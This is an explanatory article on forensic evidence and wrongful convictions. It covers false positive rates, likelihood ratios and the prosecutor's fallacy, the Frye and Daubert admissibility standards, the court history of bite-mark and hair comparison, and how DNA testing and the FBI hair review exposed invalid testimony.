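# AI tools in criminal forensics and the history of wrongful convictions

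## How forensic evidence is judged: error rates, likelihood ratios and admissibility

Forensic science uses scientific and technical methods to answer questions in legal cases, such as whose blood is on a watch or which gun fired a bullet. Courts in the United States have accepted it for more than a century, and for much of that time this included methods whose accuracy nobody had measured. Juries convicted people based on bite marks and strands of hair, and DNA tests later cleared some of them. Police now also use software, some of it built with artificial intelligence (AI), to interpret DNA from several people at once, search photo databases for a face, detect gunshots and sharpen video. To judge these programs, courts need largely the same ideas from statistics and the law of evidence that they need to judge human examiners.

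### From matching features to guilt

Many of the disputed methods are forms of feature comparison, which means deciding whether a trace (a bite, hair, print, bullet or face) and a known sample come from the same source by comparing their visible features. Suppose police find a fingerprint on the window frame of a burgled house. An examiner sees that its ridges agree with those of the suspect's print in several places and infers that the suspect's finger made it. The prosecutor then asks the jury to infer that the suspect touched the frame during the burglary and is therefore the burglar.

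Any of these inferences can fail while the others hold. Two fingers can leave prints that look alike, especially when a print is smudged or partial. Or the print may be the suspect's, left when he cleaned the windows a week earlier. The examiner's training helps her decide whether two prints share a source, but not when or why he touched the frame, and expert witnesses sometimes testify beyond their expertise. John Morgan, a consultant, reviewed the forensic evidence in hundreds of overturned convictions for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm. According to the institute's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023), witnesses testifying about gunshot residue often did not make clear that a person can pick up the particles second-hand.

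In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings investigation to the wrong man. Spanish investigators had lifted the print from a plastic bag of detonator caps, and a computer search of the FBI's fingerprint database turned up Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had never been to Spain. Three FBI specialists confirmed the match on 15 points of similarity. Mayfield spent time under arrest before the Spanish authorities matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as Sharman recounts in *Zombie Forensics*. The specialists had no measurement of how often a stranger's print would look that similar when a computer had picked it out of a huge database for its similarity.

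### Two kinds of error

An examiner makes a false positive error by declaring a match between samples from different sources, and a false negative error by declaring that samples from the same source differ. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of comparisons in which the sources were different. If an examiner compares 1,000 such pairs and calls 10 of them matches, her false positive rate is 1%. The false negative rate uses the same calculation for pairs that share a source, so 25 misses in 500 such pairs is a rate of 5%.

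An examiner who requires more points of agreement before declaring a match will make fewer false positives and more false negatives. False positives are the more obvious danger to an innocent suspect, but a false negative can also harm him if it rules out the person who committed the crime.

Measuring either rate takes samples whose true source somebody knows, and ordinary casework does not supply them. Nor do cases that have already gone wrong. Morgan looked at 87 fingerprint examinations from overturned convictions and found at least one error in the handling of 46% of them, and a wrong identification or classification in 18%. Sharman goes on to treat the 18% as an error rate that one might apply, even in part, to certified examiners. It can't do that job. All 87 examinations came from cases that ended in a wrongful conviction, so the percentage describes known failures, and the rate across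 all fingerprint work could be far lower. (Morgan also traced almost all of the fingerprint errors to fraud or to uncertified examiners who broke basic standards.)

### What a match is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a match by how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. If an examiner never misses a true match and wrongly declares a match in 1% of different-source comparisons, the probability that she reports a match is 1 if the suspect is the source and 0.01 if he is not. Her reported match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.01, or 100.

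A likelihood ratio of 100 can fall far short of proof. If 10,000 people in a town could have left the trace, and nothing else connects any of them to the crime, the person who left it will match, but so will about 1% of the other 9,999, or roughly 100 people. The suspect is one of about 101 people who would match, so the probability that he is the source is about 1%.

Written as a rule (Bayes' theorem, in its odds form), the sum is:

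odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

The odds before the match are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 100 gives 100 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.99%. The same match would give a much higher probability if other evidence had already ruled out most of the candidates.

| People who could have left the trace | Probability that the suspect is the source, before the match | After a match with a likelihood ratio of 100 |
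|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

When an innocent person would match a trace only 1% of the time, people often wrongly conclude that a matching suspect has only a 1% chance of being innocent. Lawyers and statisticians call this the prosecutor's fallacy. In a town of 10,000 where anyone is equally likely to have left the trace, about 100 innocent people would match, so the chance that someone other than the suspect left it is about 99%.

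Nobody knows the size of the pool of possible sources, and jurors don't do this arithmetic. The size of the pool depends on the rest of the evidence, which is for the jury to weigh. That is one reason for an expert to testify about the likelihood ratio and not the probability of guilt. But a weak match still does little to identify the source, especially when it is the main reason police suspected someone, as after a database search, because the pool is then large.

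Suppose an analyst testifies that only one person in a billion has the features found in a trace, and that she reports a false match in one of every 100 comparisons between samples from different people, because of errors such as swapped tubes or misread smudges. An innocent suspect could be reported as a match through coincidence, with a chance of one in a billion, or through error, with a chance of one in 100. The combined chance is almost exactly one in 100, so the likelihood ratio of her report is about 100, not a billion. If the suspect is one of 10,000 townspeople who were equally likely to have left the trace, the reported match makes the suspect only about 1% likely to be the source. A jury told only the one-in-a-billion figure could reasonably put that probability above 99.99%. Finding rarer features would barely change the likelihood ratio, while halving the error rate would roughly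 double it.

Real false positive rates can be higher than 1 in 100. Sharman writes that in 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the few rigorous studies of fingerprint examiners and reported rates as high as 1 in 18. At that rate, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of at most 18.

An average error rate may not be right for a particular examiner and trace. A clear print is easier to judge than a smudged one, and a second examiner may catch the first one's mistake, but only if the second forms an independent opinion. The FBI's review of the Mayfield case found that supervisors had made the initial match and that the examiners under them apparently felt pressure to confirm it. In an experiment that Sharman describes, researchers gave five analysts a pair of prints and falsely told them that these were the mismatched Mayfield prints. Four of the five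 changed their assessments.

### What a court asks before the jury hears it

In an American trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert, and the jury decides how much to believe. Early judges required little before admitting expert testimony. In 1911 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the murder conviction of Thomas Jennings, which a newspaper of the time called the country's first on fingerprint evidence. The court reasoned that the method was in "such general and common use" that courts had to recognize it.

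In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington, DC refused to allow an early lie-detector test and held that a scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field. Some state courts still apply the Frye test, as Jeng (2024) notes in *Wrongful Convictions Revealed the Dangers of Trusting Unvalidated Science*. The result depends heavily on whom the judge counts as the field, because people who practice a technique for a living will nearly always accept it. A judge can also apply the test strictly. When prosecutors in the Bronx offered DNA evidence in the murder trial of Joseph Castro in 1989, the court held a 12-week hearing. It found DNA identification generally accepted, but said that such a hearing should also establish whether the laboratory had in substance performed the accepted tests.

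The Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts in 1993. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* was a civil suit over a morning-sickness drug, and the justices used it to make trial judges the gatekeepers of scientific testimony. Jeng lists the five factors that a judge considers:

- whether the technique can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
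- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards exist to control how practitioners use it;
- whether it has won wide acceptance among the relevant scientists.

General acceptance, the entire Frye test, is now one of several factors, and none is decisive. The drawback is that a court can admit evidence without an agreed error rate. In *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), a federal appeals court applied these factors to fingerprint examination. It found the underlying theory testable, thought that checking by enough analysts could serve as something like peer review, and pointed to professional standards and a century of acceptance. Opinions conflicted on whether anyone could calculate an error rate for the examiners' procedure. The court still held the evidence admissible, although the value of a match depends on that rate.

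Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the gatekeeping duty. The witness must be qualified as an expert, and the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case at hand. The party that calls the expert has to show the judge that all this is more likely than not, a burden that an amendment in 2023 spelled out. With most forensic evidence that party is the prosecution, and the defense does not have to prove the method bad. When the defense calls its own expert, it carries the same burden. (Authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is, falls under a separate rule, Rule 901.)

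The "more likely than not" standard for admitting expert testimony is much lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard for conviction. It also applies only to whether the testimony is reliable, not to how strong a reliable match is. A judge can properly admit a match with a likelihood ratio of 100, and a jury can then badly overrate it. Rule 702 binds only federal courts. States, which try most crimes, have their own versions of the rule or still use Frye.

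Most forensic evidence never undergoes any of these tests. Well over 95% of American convictions come from guilty pleas, by Sharman's figure, and a defendant who pleads guilty usually gives up the chance to have a judge examine the science. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, for example, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory had tested the substances they were carrying, which turned out not to be illegal drugs. Nearly 140 defendants had their convictions overturned over four years ending in 2016, according to a report by the National Registry of Exonerations, a university-run database, quoted in Levy (2026), *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*.

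### Counting exonerations

An exoneration is the official clearing of a convicted person after new evidence of innocence. Under the definition in the National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data*, the person must be free of every consequence of the conviction. An authority must also have declared the person innocent, or granted a full pardon, an acquittal or a dismissal of all related charges after evidence of innocence emerged that was not presented at trial. That evidence need not be the stated reason for the decision, so an exoneration is not always a formal finding of innocence. Other bodies use the word differently, and there is no universal definition, according to NYU School of Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026). The paper discusses a complaint that a district attorney's office gave a "false impression" by letting all of its overturned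 cases pass as exonerations, when the people were not always innocent.

The National Registry of Exonerations' *All Graphs* page listed 3,754 exonerations in the United States since 1989 as of late 2025. Jeng reports that flawed forensic science contributed to nearly 30% of the roughly 3,500 on record in October 2024, or about a thousand. The share was 40% in 2025 (39 of 97 exonerations) and 28% in 2024 (44 of 158), according to Registry figures quoted by Levy. The share rose even though the number of such cases fell, because 2025 had the lowest yearly total in any of the Registry's annual reports since 2013. Yearly totals vary with clusters of drug cases, and they also grow after publication. The Registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 147 exonerations for 2024, and the Registry later learned of 11 more.

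The label "false or misleading forensic evidence" covers expert evidence that may have led to a wrong conclusion and contributed to the conviction, even if it was not the main cause. Juries in Pennsylvania convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murder in 1983 and again in 1988, and he spent more than 40 years in prison before his exoneration in October 2025. His lawyers had found evidence that undermined a key witness and mistakes in the state expert's analysis of the bullet wounds. The Registry lists perjury or false accusation and official misconduct in his case alongside the forensic evidence, and there is no way to test whether the juries would have convicted him if only one of these had been absent.

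Jon Gould, who studies wrongful convictions at the University of California, Irvine, prefers the word "factors" to "causes" because earlier studies had no control group of correct convictions. The Registry also sometimes applies its forensic error label too broadly. According to the National Institute of Justice, Morgan reviewed 732 cases with that label and found a forensic error in 635 and none in the other 97. But the Registry warns that many of its totals are undercounts, because it applies its codes only where it has positive evidence.

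Most of the real errors were something other than a forensic scientist's wrong identification, such as overstated testimony or evidence that police never collected or reported. Of 130 errors in drug analysis, 129 came from field test kits and one from a laboratory. Morgan judged that better technology, or better standards for practice and testimony, might have prevented, at the time of trial, about half of the wrongful convictions he analyzed.

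## Bite-mark and hair comparison enter the courts, 1950s to 1990s

American courts accepted bite-mark comparison and microscopic hair comparison, both forms of feature comparison, without knowing the false positive rate of either. Bowers (2018) traces most such pattern-matching methods to police examiners and to experts whom courts had allowed to testify. He contrasts them with methods that crime laboratories adopted from universities.

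### Matching teeth to a wound

A forensic dentist, or odontologist, photographed the bite mark beside a ruler so that he could print it at life size, and if the mark was deep he might also take a cast of it. He took impressions of the suspect's teeth, usually under a warrant, and made models from them. He then traced the biting edges of the front teeth onto a transparent sheet and laid it over the photograph, or held the model against the photograph. He looked for agreement in the width of the jaw, the spacing and angle of the teeth, and any gaps or chips.

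Finally, the dentist chose a conclusion. The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies forensic dentists, published a scale that ran from excluding the suspect, through "possible" and "probable", to "reasonable medical certainty", which meant virtual certainty that the suspect was the biter. None of these terms was based on a measured error rate, so two dentists could choose different terms for the same bruise without either breaking a rule.

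Bite-mark comparison assumes that human teeth are unique and that a bite records enough of that uniqueness to identify the biter, according to Pretty and Turnbull, as cited in *A Novel Computer-Assisted Method of Bite Mark Analysis for Gender Determination*. The first assumption had little research behind it. According to *Exploring the degrees of distortion in simulated human bite marks*, studies of tooth shape in the 1970s were superficial, and dentists "confirmed" uniqueness in their own courtroom statements. Saks, Albright, Bohan and their colleagues evaluated 13 studies of the question in *Forensic bitemark identification* (2016) and found none that could support the assumption, as Decisions in Dentistry (2016) reported.

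A bite usually records only the edges of some front teeth, so two different mouths can leave marks that nobody can tell apart. Even if everyone's teeth were proven unique, a court would still need to know how often that happens.

The second assumption is weaker still, because skin records impressions poorly. It stretches unevenly, depending on the tissue beneath it, and the mark changes shape when the body moves. A photograph taken in the mortuary may show a different pattern from the one the teeth left while the victim was struggling.

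### Matching hairs

A hair examiner collected loose hairs from the scene or the victim's clothing and took a sample from the suspect's head, usually dozens of hairs because those on one head vary. She mounted them on slides and viewed them under a comparison microscope, two microscopes joined to show both hairs side by side. She compared their color, the size and spread of the pigment granules, and the diameter and how it changed along the shaft. She also compared the overlapping scales on the surface and the medulla, a core that may be continuous, broken or missing.

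Examiners carefully defined many of these features. Under the guidelines of ASTEE, a society of trace evidence examiners, a medulla is "fragmented" when its visible parts cover less of the hair than the gaps between them. But defining each feature doesn't establish how alike two hairs must be overall. Examiners can describe a hair by more than 20 characteristics, many of them subjective, according to *Hair analysis is a flawed forensic technique, study says* (2016), and the same examiner may describe the same hair differently the second time.

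If a hair examiner saw a real difference between the crime-scene hair and the suspect's, she excluded him. If she saw none, she could properly report only that the hair could have come from him. The microscopist Palenik told Mental Floss that an examiner can say two hairs are indistinguishable, but added, "That's not the same thing as saying they came from the same person."

### A block of cheese

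The Reverend George Burroughs was hanged at Salem in 1692 for witchcraft that supposedly included biting his victims. But the first reported bite-mark case in the modern sense began in December 1952, when someone broke into Oscar Peacock's grocery store in Aspermont, Texas, took two bottles of whiskey and 13 silver dollars, and left tooth marks in a large piece of cheese (Metcalf and Klim-Lemann, *Doyle*, 2019). Police had already arrested James Doyle for public drunkenness, with 13 silver dollars on him. On a hunch, the sheriff asked him to bite another piece of cheese, and Doyle did.

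A state firearms examiner photographed both pieces of cheese, made plaster casts and measured the marks with calipers. He concluded that the same teeth had bitten both, and a dentist who studied the casts and photographs agreed. Cheese holds the shape of a bite much better than skin does, and the silver dollars were strong evidence by themselves.

In *Doyle v. State* (1954), Doyle's lawyer argued only that biting the cheese amounted to a confession and that nobody had given his client the warning the law required. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals disagreed and saw no important difference from the cases on fingerprints and footprints, meaning that police could take the bite without a warning. Neither the appeal nor the ruling addressed the accuracy of the comparison or whether a bite could identify a person as a fingerprint was thought to, though forensic dentists have often cited the case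 since.

### People v. Marx

In *People v. Marx* (1975), the California Court of Appeal considered whether bite-mark evidence was admissible. Lovey Benovsky, an elderly woman in whose home Walter Marx lodged at weekends, was strangled in February 1974, and the coroner noticed what he thought were tooth marks on her nose. Marx refused to let a dentist take impressions of his teeth and spent 40 days in jail before he gave in. By then Benovsky had been autopsied and embalmed, and was buried in Texas. Investigators exhumed her about seven weeks after her death and took a cast of her nose.

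Three dentists testified that Marx had made the bite, one of them "without a doubt". The defense called its own dentist. The appeal judges conceded that there was "no established science of identifying persons from bite marks" and no evidence of "systematic, orderly experimentation". California applied the Frye test of general acceptance, under which that looks like a reason to exclude the testimony.

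The judges decided that Frye was not the deciding test. In their view, it guards against techniques that a judge or jury must take on faith, such as a lie detector, whose graph only the operator can interpret. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, had seen the models, the X-rays and dozens of slides, and could compare the teeth and the wound himself. The dentists had also used established techniques, such as photography and microscopy, to solve a new problem.

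This reasoning skips the step that most needed checking, estimating how many other people's teeth would also line up with the mark. Examining one suspect's teeth can't show this, even when anyone can see that a crooked tooth lines up. A likelihood ratio depends on this information, and no exhibit in the courtroom contained it. Photographs and X-rays can record a wound accurately, but the conclusion drawn from them may still be wrong.

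The trial judge had been more cautious than the experts. He said he was not sure the bite mark alone would rule out reasonable doubt, and he convicted Marx of voluntary manslaughter on all the evidence together. Later courts treated the case as general permission to admit bite-mark testimony before juries.

### The Bundy trial and the growth of precedent

Ted Bundy's 1979 trial in Florida made bite-mark comparison famous. It was one of the country's first nationally televised criminal trials, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Ole Miss News, and viewers watched dental experts compare his crooked teeth with a bite on a murdered student, Lisa Levy. The dentist Richard Souviron had judged from the wound that the biter's teeth were badly aligned, which helped police get a warrant for impressions of Bundy's teeth, according to a DentalCare training course. Two dentists told the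 jury that the bite was Bundy's. They said teeth vary enough for bite marks to identify a person with a high degree of reliability.

The jury also heard from a witness who had seen a man leaving the house, and from an analyst who had compared Bundy's hair with hairs found in a knotted pair of pantyhose at a second crime scene. The analyst said only that the hairs had the same characteristics as Bundy's and could have come from him. This evidence strengthened the case against Bundy, but his conviction could not show how often dentists identified the source of a bite mark correctly.

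Bundy's lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had shown the comparison techniques to be reliable, though they did not contest that every person's teeth are distinctive. In *Theodore Robert Bundy vs. State of Florida* (1984), the Florida Supreme Court repeated the argument from *Marx* that jurors could see the comparison for themselves. It also likened bite marks to hair comparison and cited two of its own decisions from 1980 and 1981. Florida courts already admitted hair comparison, although its reliability had not been measured either.

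In 1978 California's Court of Appeal ruled that bite-mark identification had won general acceptance, based on the testimony of the three dentists in Marx, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, a research organization in Washington. Three years earlier the same court had said that no established science existed, and the main change since then was that a court had accepted the dentists' testimony.

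After the Bundy decision, a judge could settle whether to admit bite-mark testimony by citing an earlier case. Less than three months later, in September 1984, the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld another conviction in *Maynard v. State* with a single paragraph citing Bundy and one other case. In *Mitchell v. State*, which the Florida Supreme Court decided in 1988, the defense called Lowell Levine, one of the dentists who had implicated Bundy. Levine testified that this bite mark had too few distinctive features for him to identify anyone. The judges said they had already approved bite-mark testimony in Bundy and that the jury should decide how much weight to give it.

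CSIDDS's *Bitemark Case Law* (2014) collects excerpts from 25 appeal decisions, beginning with Marx, that rejected challenges to bite-mark evidence. Courts that followed Marx did not test how accurately dentists compare bite marks. Even the 1993 Daubert decision, which told federal judges to consider error rates, made little difference to bite-mark evidence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* (Morgan, 2024) reports that no US court had ruled such evidence inadmissible as of June 2024.

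### Where the numbers came from

Dentists had almost no data from which to calculate the chance of a coincidental match. In *Marx*, the prosecution withdrew an exhibit containing statistics because the California Supreme Court had condemned bad probability evidence in an earlier case, *People v. Collins*. One of the dentists, Gerald Vale, had talked to a mathematician and become convinced that the number of possible arrangements of teeth was very large. But that number is little help in estimating how common each arrangement is, because some may be much more common than others, just as many people choose 123456 from the million possible six-digit codes.

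Some experts testified to numerical probabilities. Michigan's courts found in 1989 that bite-mark evidence had gained general acceptance. The Michigan Courts' *Bite-Mark Evidence*, a guide for judges, notes that the most frequently used expert later lost his credibility, partly because his probability testimony was flawed.

In 1974 Barry Gaudette, a hair examiner with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and the mathematician E. S. Keeping published *An Attempt at Determining Probabilities in Human Scalp Hair Comparison*. They took 861 hairs from 100 people, choosing several hairs from each head that looked different from one another. Among the 366,630 pairs of hairs from different people, Gaudette found nine that he could not tell apart, or about 1 in 40,700.

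In a real case an examiner compares the hair from the scene with several of the suspect's, and each comparison is another chance of a coincidence. Gaudette and Keeping assumed nine different-looking hairs from the suspect:

chance of a coincidental match ≈ 9 × (1 ÷ 40,700) ≈ 1 in 4,500

The arithmetic is fine if the nine chances are roughly independent, but the study could not support the way people used the result. For one thing, Gaudette knew that the hairs in these pairs came from different heads. An examiner who knows there is a difference will tend to keep looking until he finds one. In casework, he doesn't know whether the hairs differ, and the police may have told him they have the right man. A proper test would have mixed in pairs from the same head without telling Gaudette which they were.

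The figure is also an average over everyone in the sample, and many of those comparisons were easy, such as a blond hair against a black one. Police don't pick suspects at random. If a witness saw a man with straight brown hair, most of the innocent people police might arrest will also have straight brown hair, so a coincidental match among them is more likely. Nobody could say how much more likely, because no database recorded how common each feature was in the population.

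The 366,630 comparisons also make the study look larger than it was, because a hundred people form only 4,950 pairs of people. If each of the nine matches involved a different pair, about 1 pair in 550 had hairs that Gaudette couldn't distinguish.

Aitken and Robertson, in *A contribution to the discussion of probabilities and human hair comparisons*, urged caution about the 1 in 4,500 figure and argued that examiners needed a likelihood ratio. That ratio depends on how often a suspect's own hair would match, as well as how often someone else's would, and the figure covers only the second. A suspect's own hair would not always match, since a hair can differ from every hair in a sample from the same head. If it matched only half the time, the likelihood ratio would be 2,250.

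Even with a likelihood ratio of 4,500, there would be only about a 31% chance that the hair came from the suspect if 10,000 people were equally likely sources before the comparison.

Jurors sometimes heard far more extreme figures than 1 in 4,500. A study of 100 people could not have produced the figure of one in 10 million that, according to Mental Floss, jurors heard at the murder trial of Santae Tribble in Washington, DC.

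### The practitioners' case

The people who gave this evidence had expertise, and many believed they were being careful. Reidar Sognnaes, the senior dentist in Marx, was the founding dean of the dental school at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had worked on identifying the remains of Adolf Hitler and Eva Braun. Vale, who ran forensic dentistry for the Los Angeles coroner, told the court that he had refused to give a definite opinion on any earlier bite mark he was sent, because none was detailed enough. In 1984 the certifying board issued guidelines for collecting bite-mark evidence.

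Vale could also cite cases where the method seemed to work very well. In 1985 a burglar left a bite in some cheese, and Vale matched the odd grooves to a suspect's notched, crooked lower teeth. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the suspect dropped his alibi and pleaded guilty.

Hair examiners had a more modest defense, which I find the better of the two.

Supporters of hair comparison presented the microscope as a screening step. It was quick and cheap, left the hair intact, and could clear a suspect whose hair was plainly different. Before DNA testing, examiners had few other ways to analyze a shed hair. Supporters maintained that properly trained technicians following correct procedures should reach the same conclusions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison*. They could also cite a study by Strauss that reported no errors in 4,900 comparisons.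 Even if those comparisons were independent and as hard as real ones, that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 1,600.

The method is defensible as a screen if the examiner says only that the evidence "could have come from him" and the jury understands how little that may mean. Problems arose when a failure to exclude someone was treated as an identification.

The appeal to training and experience is weaker, because experience improves judgment only when people find out whether they were right. A dentist soon learns if he has filled a tooth badly, but a dentist who matched a bite mark learned only whether the jury convicted, and his own testimony had influenced the verdict. Identifying the dead doesn't provide the missing feedback either, because it compares a body's teeth with dental records and X-rays, which hold far more detail than a bruise.

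### Why nobody measured the errors

The judges in Marx wondered whether bites in human flesh were common enough for orderly experiments ever to be possible. Yet their opinion mentions that Vale, while preparing the case, persuaded a police officer to let him "bite" the officer's arm and nose with the casts of Marx's teeth. He could have made marks the same way with casts from 50 volunteers and asked other dentists, who did not know the answers, to match the marks to the teeth. This small black-box study would not have required bites from real crimes.

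Few people had a reason to test bite-mark comparison. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times counted only a handful of forensic dentists in the country, and a bad result would have damaged their standing in court. Police laboratories had cases to finish, and prosecutors were winning with the evidence. University scientists had the skills to test the method, but it had not come from their departments.

Defense lawyers had reason to test the reliability of bite-mark comparison but lacked the means. A lawyer with one client and a trial date could hire a rival dentist to dispute the match, but could hardly pay for a study of how often dentists were wrong. Some lawyers did not see that the method itself could be challenged. Doyle's lawyer never questioned the comparison, and Marx's lawyer objected so unclearly that the appeal judges had to give him the benefit of the doubt about what the objection was.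 In Oklahoma, the defendant in *Kennedy v. State* did make the central point, that the field had no "accepted standard", but by then prosecutors could cite decisions from other states.

Appeal judges reviewed only what the lawyers had put before the trial court, and asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion. Trial judges could leave doubts about the technique to the jury as a question of how much weight the evidence deserved, as Bundy's judge did with the details of the dentists' comparison. The jurors then had to judge the reliability of an untested method with the help of the experts who practiced it.

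## How DNA testing exposed the errors, 1989 to 2026

DNA testing gave courts an independent way to check whether a hair examiner or a forensic dentist had linked the right person to a crime. Casework seldom reveals the true source of a hair or a bruise. Laboratories, hospitals and police stores had kept swabs, stains and hairs from many old cases, and scientists could test them decades after the trial and compare the results with the expert's testimony.

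Nuclear DNA, which people inherit from both parents, differs between any two people except identical twins. Laboratories can recover it from blood, semen or the root of a hair. Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the cell's nucleus, and a mother passes it to all her children. Relatives on the mother's side therefore share it, and unrelated people sometimes do, so it identifies a person much less precisely. However, it survives in hairs without a root.

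A DNA test is most powerful when it rules someone out. An analyst can show that a stain came from someone else by finding a genuine difference between its DNA profile and the suspect's, whereas arguing that it came from the suspect requires knowing how rare his profile is. A judge reopening the case must still decide whether the exclusion clears the suspect, because semen in a rape case may have come from the attacker or from consensual sex before the attack.

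In 1979 an Illinois jury convicted Gary Dotson of rape, and he was sentenced to 25 to 50 years. His accuser later said she had invented the attack to hide consensual sex with her boyfriend, but the governor refused to pardon Dotson. In 1988 the forensic scientist Edward Blake tested the semen and found it could have come from the boyfriend but not from Dotson. The next year Dotson became the first convicted person in the United States to be cleared by DNA testing, as Garrett and Neufeld (2009) recount in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*.

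Blake also found an error in the original testimony. The state's analyst had told the jury that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. But the accuser also had type B blood, and the sample mixed her fluids with the semen. All of the type B substance could have come from her, so the man could have had any blood type. The testimony made the evidence seem about nine times more probable if Dotson was the source than if another white man was (1 ÷ 0.11). The real likelihood ratio was 1, so the evidence was worthless against him. The analyst's laboratory work was sound, but he misstated its meaning to the jury.

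### What experts told juries

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, wanted to know how common such testimony was. By early 2009 DNA testing had cleared 232 people after conviction. Garrett and Neufeld identified 156 whose trials had included forensic testimony, and obtained transcripts of 137 trials in which the prosecution had called the expert. They read each transcript using categories they had set in advance. They counted testimony as invalid if no empirical data supported the expert's conclusion, and did not assess whether the expert had made laboratory errors.

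In 82 of the 137 trials, or 60%, a prosecution expert gave invalid testimony. Invalid testimony appeared in 57 of 100 trials with blood typing, 25 of 65 with hair comparison, 4 of 6 with bite marks and 3 of 11 with DNA. The 82 trials involved 72 analysts from 52 laboratories, medical practices and hospitals in 25 states, so a few rogue witnesses can't explain the pattern.

The most common type of mistake, with 48 cases, was the one the analyst made in Dotson's case. Other experts explained away evidence that favored the defendant. In Paul Kordonowy's case, tests on the victim's underwear detected type A substances, which neither she nor Kordonowy had. The analyst told the jury to disregard this and said that bacteria might have changed the reading. In Perry Mitchell's case, the semen came from a man in a group that makes up 35% of the population. The analyst halved the figure to 17.5%, apparently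 because only men produce semen, although the group also makes up 35% of men. An analyst in Timothy Durham's trial said that about 5% of people have hair of his reddish-yellow shade, a figure based on no data.

In 22 of the 55 trials without invalid testimony, the experts presented nothing that incriminated the defendant. Across all the trials, forensic evidence incriminated the defendant in 113, and experts gave invalid testimony in 80 of those, or 71%.

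Defense lawyers rarely cross-examined the analysts about the invalid claims. Only 19 trials had a defense expert, and courts routinely refused to pay for one. Both authors had represented some of the people in the sample and were not neutral, but they put the transcripts online so others could check their coding.

### Checking the microscope against mitochondrial DNA

Courts accepted microscopic hair comparison before anyone had tested examiners' casework against a second method. Houck and Budowle (2002) ran such a test in *Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons*, using 170 examinations of hairs that the FBI Laboratory had received between 1996 and 2000. In 80 of these, the examiner had associated the hair with a particular person, and mitochondrial DNA excluded that person in nine of the 80 (11%).

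They wrote "only 9" and concluded that microscopy and mitochondrial DNA testing complement each other. For example, a microscope can sometimes distinguish the hairs of two sisters, who have the same mitochondrial DNA. A presentation on the National Academies website also defends the examiners, using an analogy to blood typing. If a stain and a suspect are both type A and DNA later excludes him, the blood typing was still correct. In the same way, two hairs may really look alike although they came from different heads.

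This is a fair defense of the examiners' visual comparisons. It doesn't help a juror, who needs to know how often a hair that looks like the defendant's comes from somebody else.

The false positive rate is the share of comparisons between different people that examiners wrongly called associations. The 11% doesn't measure this, because most of the 80 hairs may well have come from the person the police suspected, and because it leaves out the hairs that examiners correctly excluded. Another 66 hairs were unsuitable for the microscope or gave inconclusive results, which leaves at most 24 examinations in which an examiner could have excluded someone. If all 24 exclusions were correct, examiners made nine false associations in 33 comparisons between different people, or 27%. The rate would be higher if there were fewer exclusions, or if some false associations went unnoticed because two people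 shared the same mitochondrial DNA. Counting the inconclusive results would lower it.

At a false positive rate of 27%, an association has a likelihood ratio of less than 4. Gaudette's experiment in the 1970s had suggested a ratio in the thousands. The FBI sample is small, but it consists of the kind of comparison that matters in court, between a crime-scene hair and a person police already had reason to suspect. Rowe (2001), in *Current Status of Microscopical Hair Comparisons*, had already urged police and courts to treat every microscopic match as provisional until a DNA test confirmed it.

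### Santae Tribble and the FBI review

In 1978 someone wearing a stocking mask killed a taxi driver in Washington, DC. Police found a stocking nearby with hairs in it and arrested Santae Tribble, a teenager. According to Garrett's article *Bad Hair* (University of Virginia School of Law), an FBI analyst testified that the hairs "matched in all microscopic characteristics" with Tribble's, and that he had only very rarely seen two people's hairs share the same characteristics. In his closing speech, the prosecutor put the chance that the hair was someone else's at one in 10 million.

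The jury convicted Tribble in 1980. His law firm, NSB, says the prosecution also used false testimony from witnesses the police had coerced. He won parole in 2003, and DNA tests in 2012 showed that the 13 hairs had come from three other people and a dog. NBC4 Washington's *D.C. Man's Murder Conviction Officially Overturned* reported that a judge granted him a certificate of innocence, citing "clear and convincing evidence" that he had not committed the crimes. Accounts of his time in prison range from 23 to 28 years. In 2016 another judge awarded him $13.2 million for 25 years of wrongful imprisonment.

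Tribble was one of three men whom DNA had cleared after three different FBI hair examiners had testified against them. In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review the Bureau's old hair cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The four organizations first settled what an examiner could legitimately say. They classed three kinds of statement as errors:

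- saying or implying that the hair came from one person and nobody else;
- giving a probability for the match, or describing it as rare in a way that suggested valid statistics;
- citing the number of hairs the examiner had compared over a career as a reason to believe the match.

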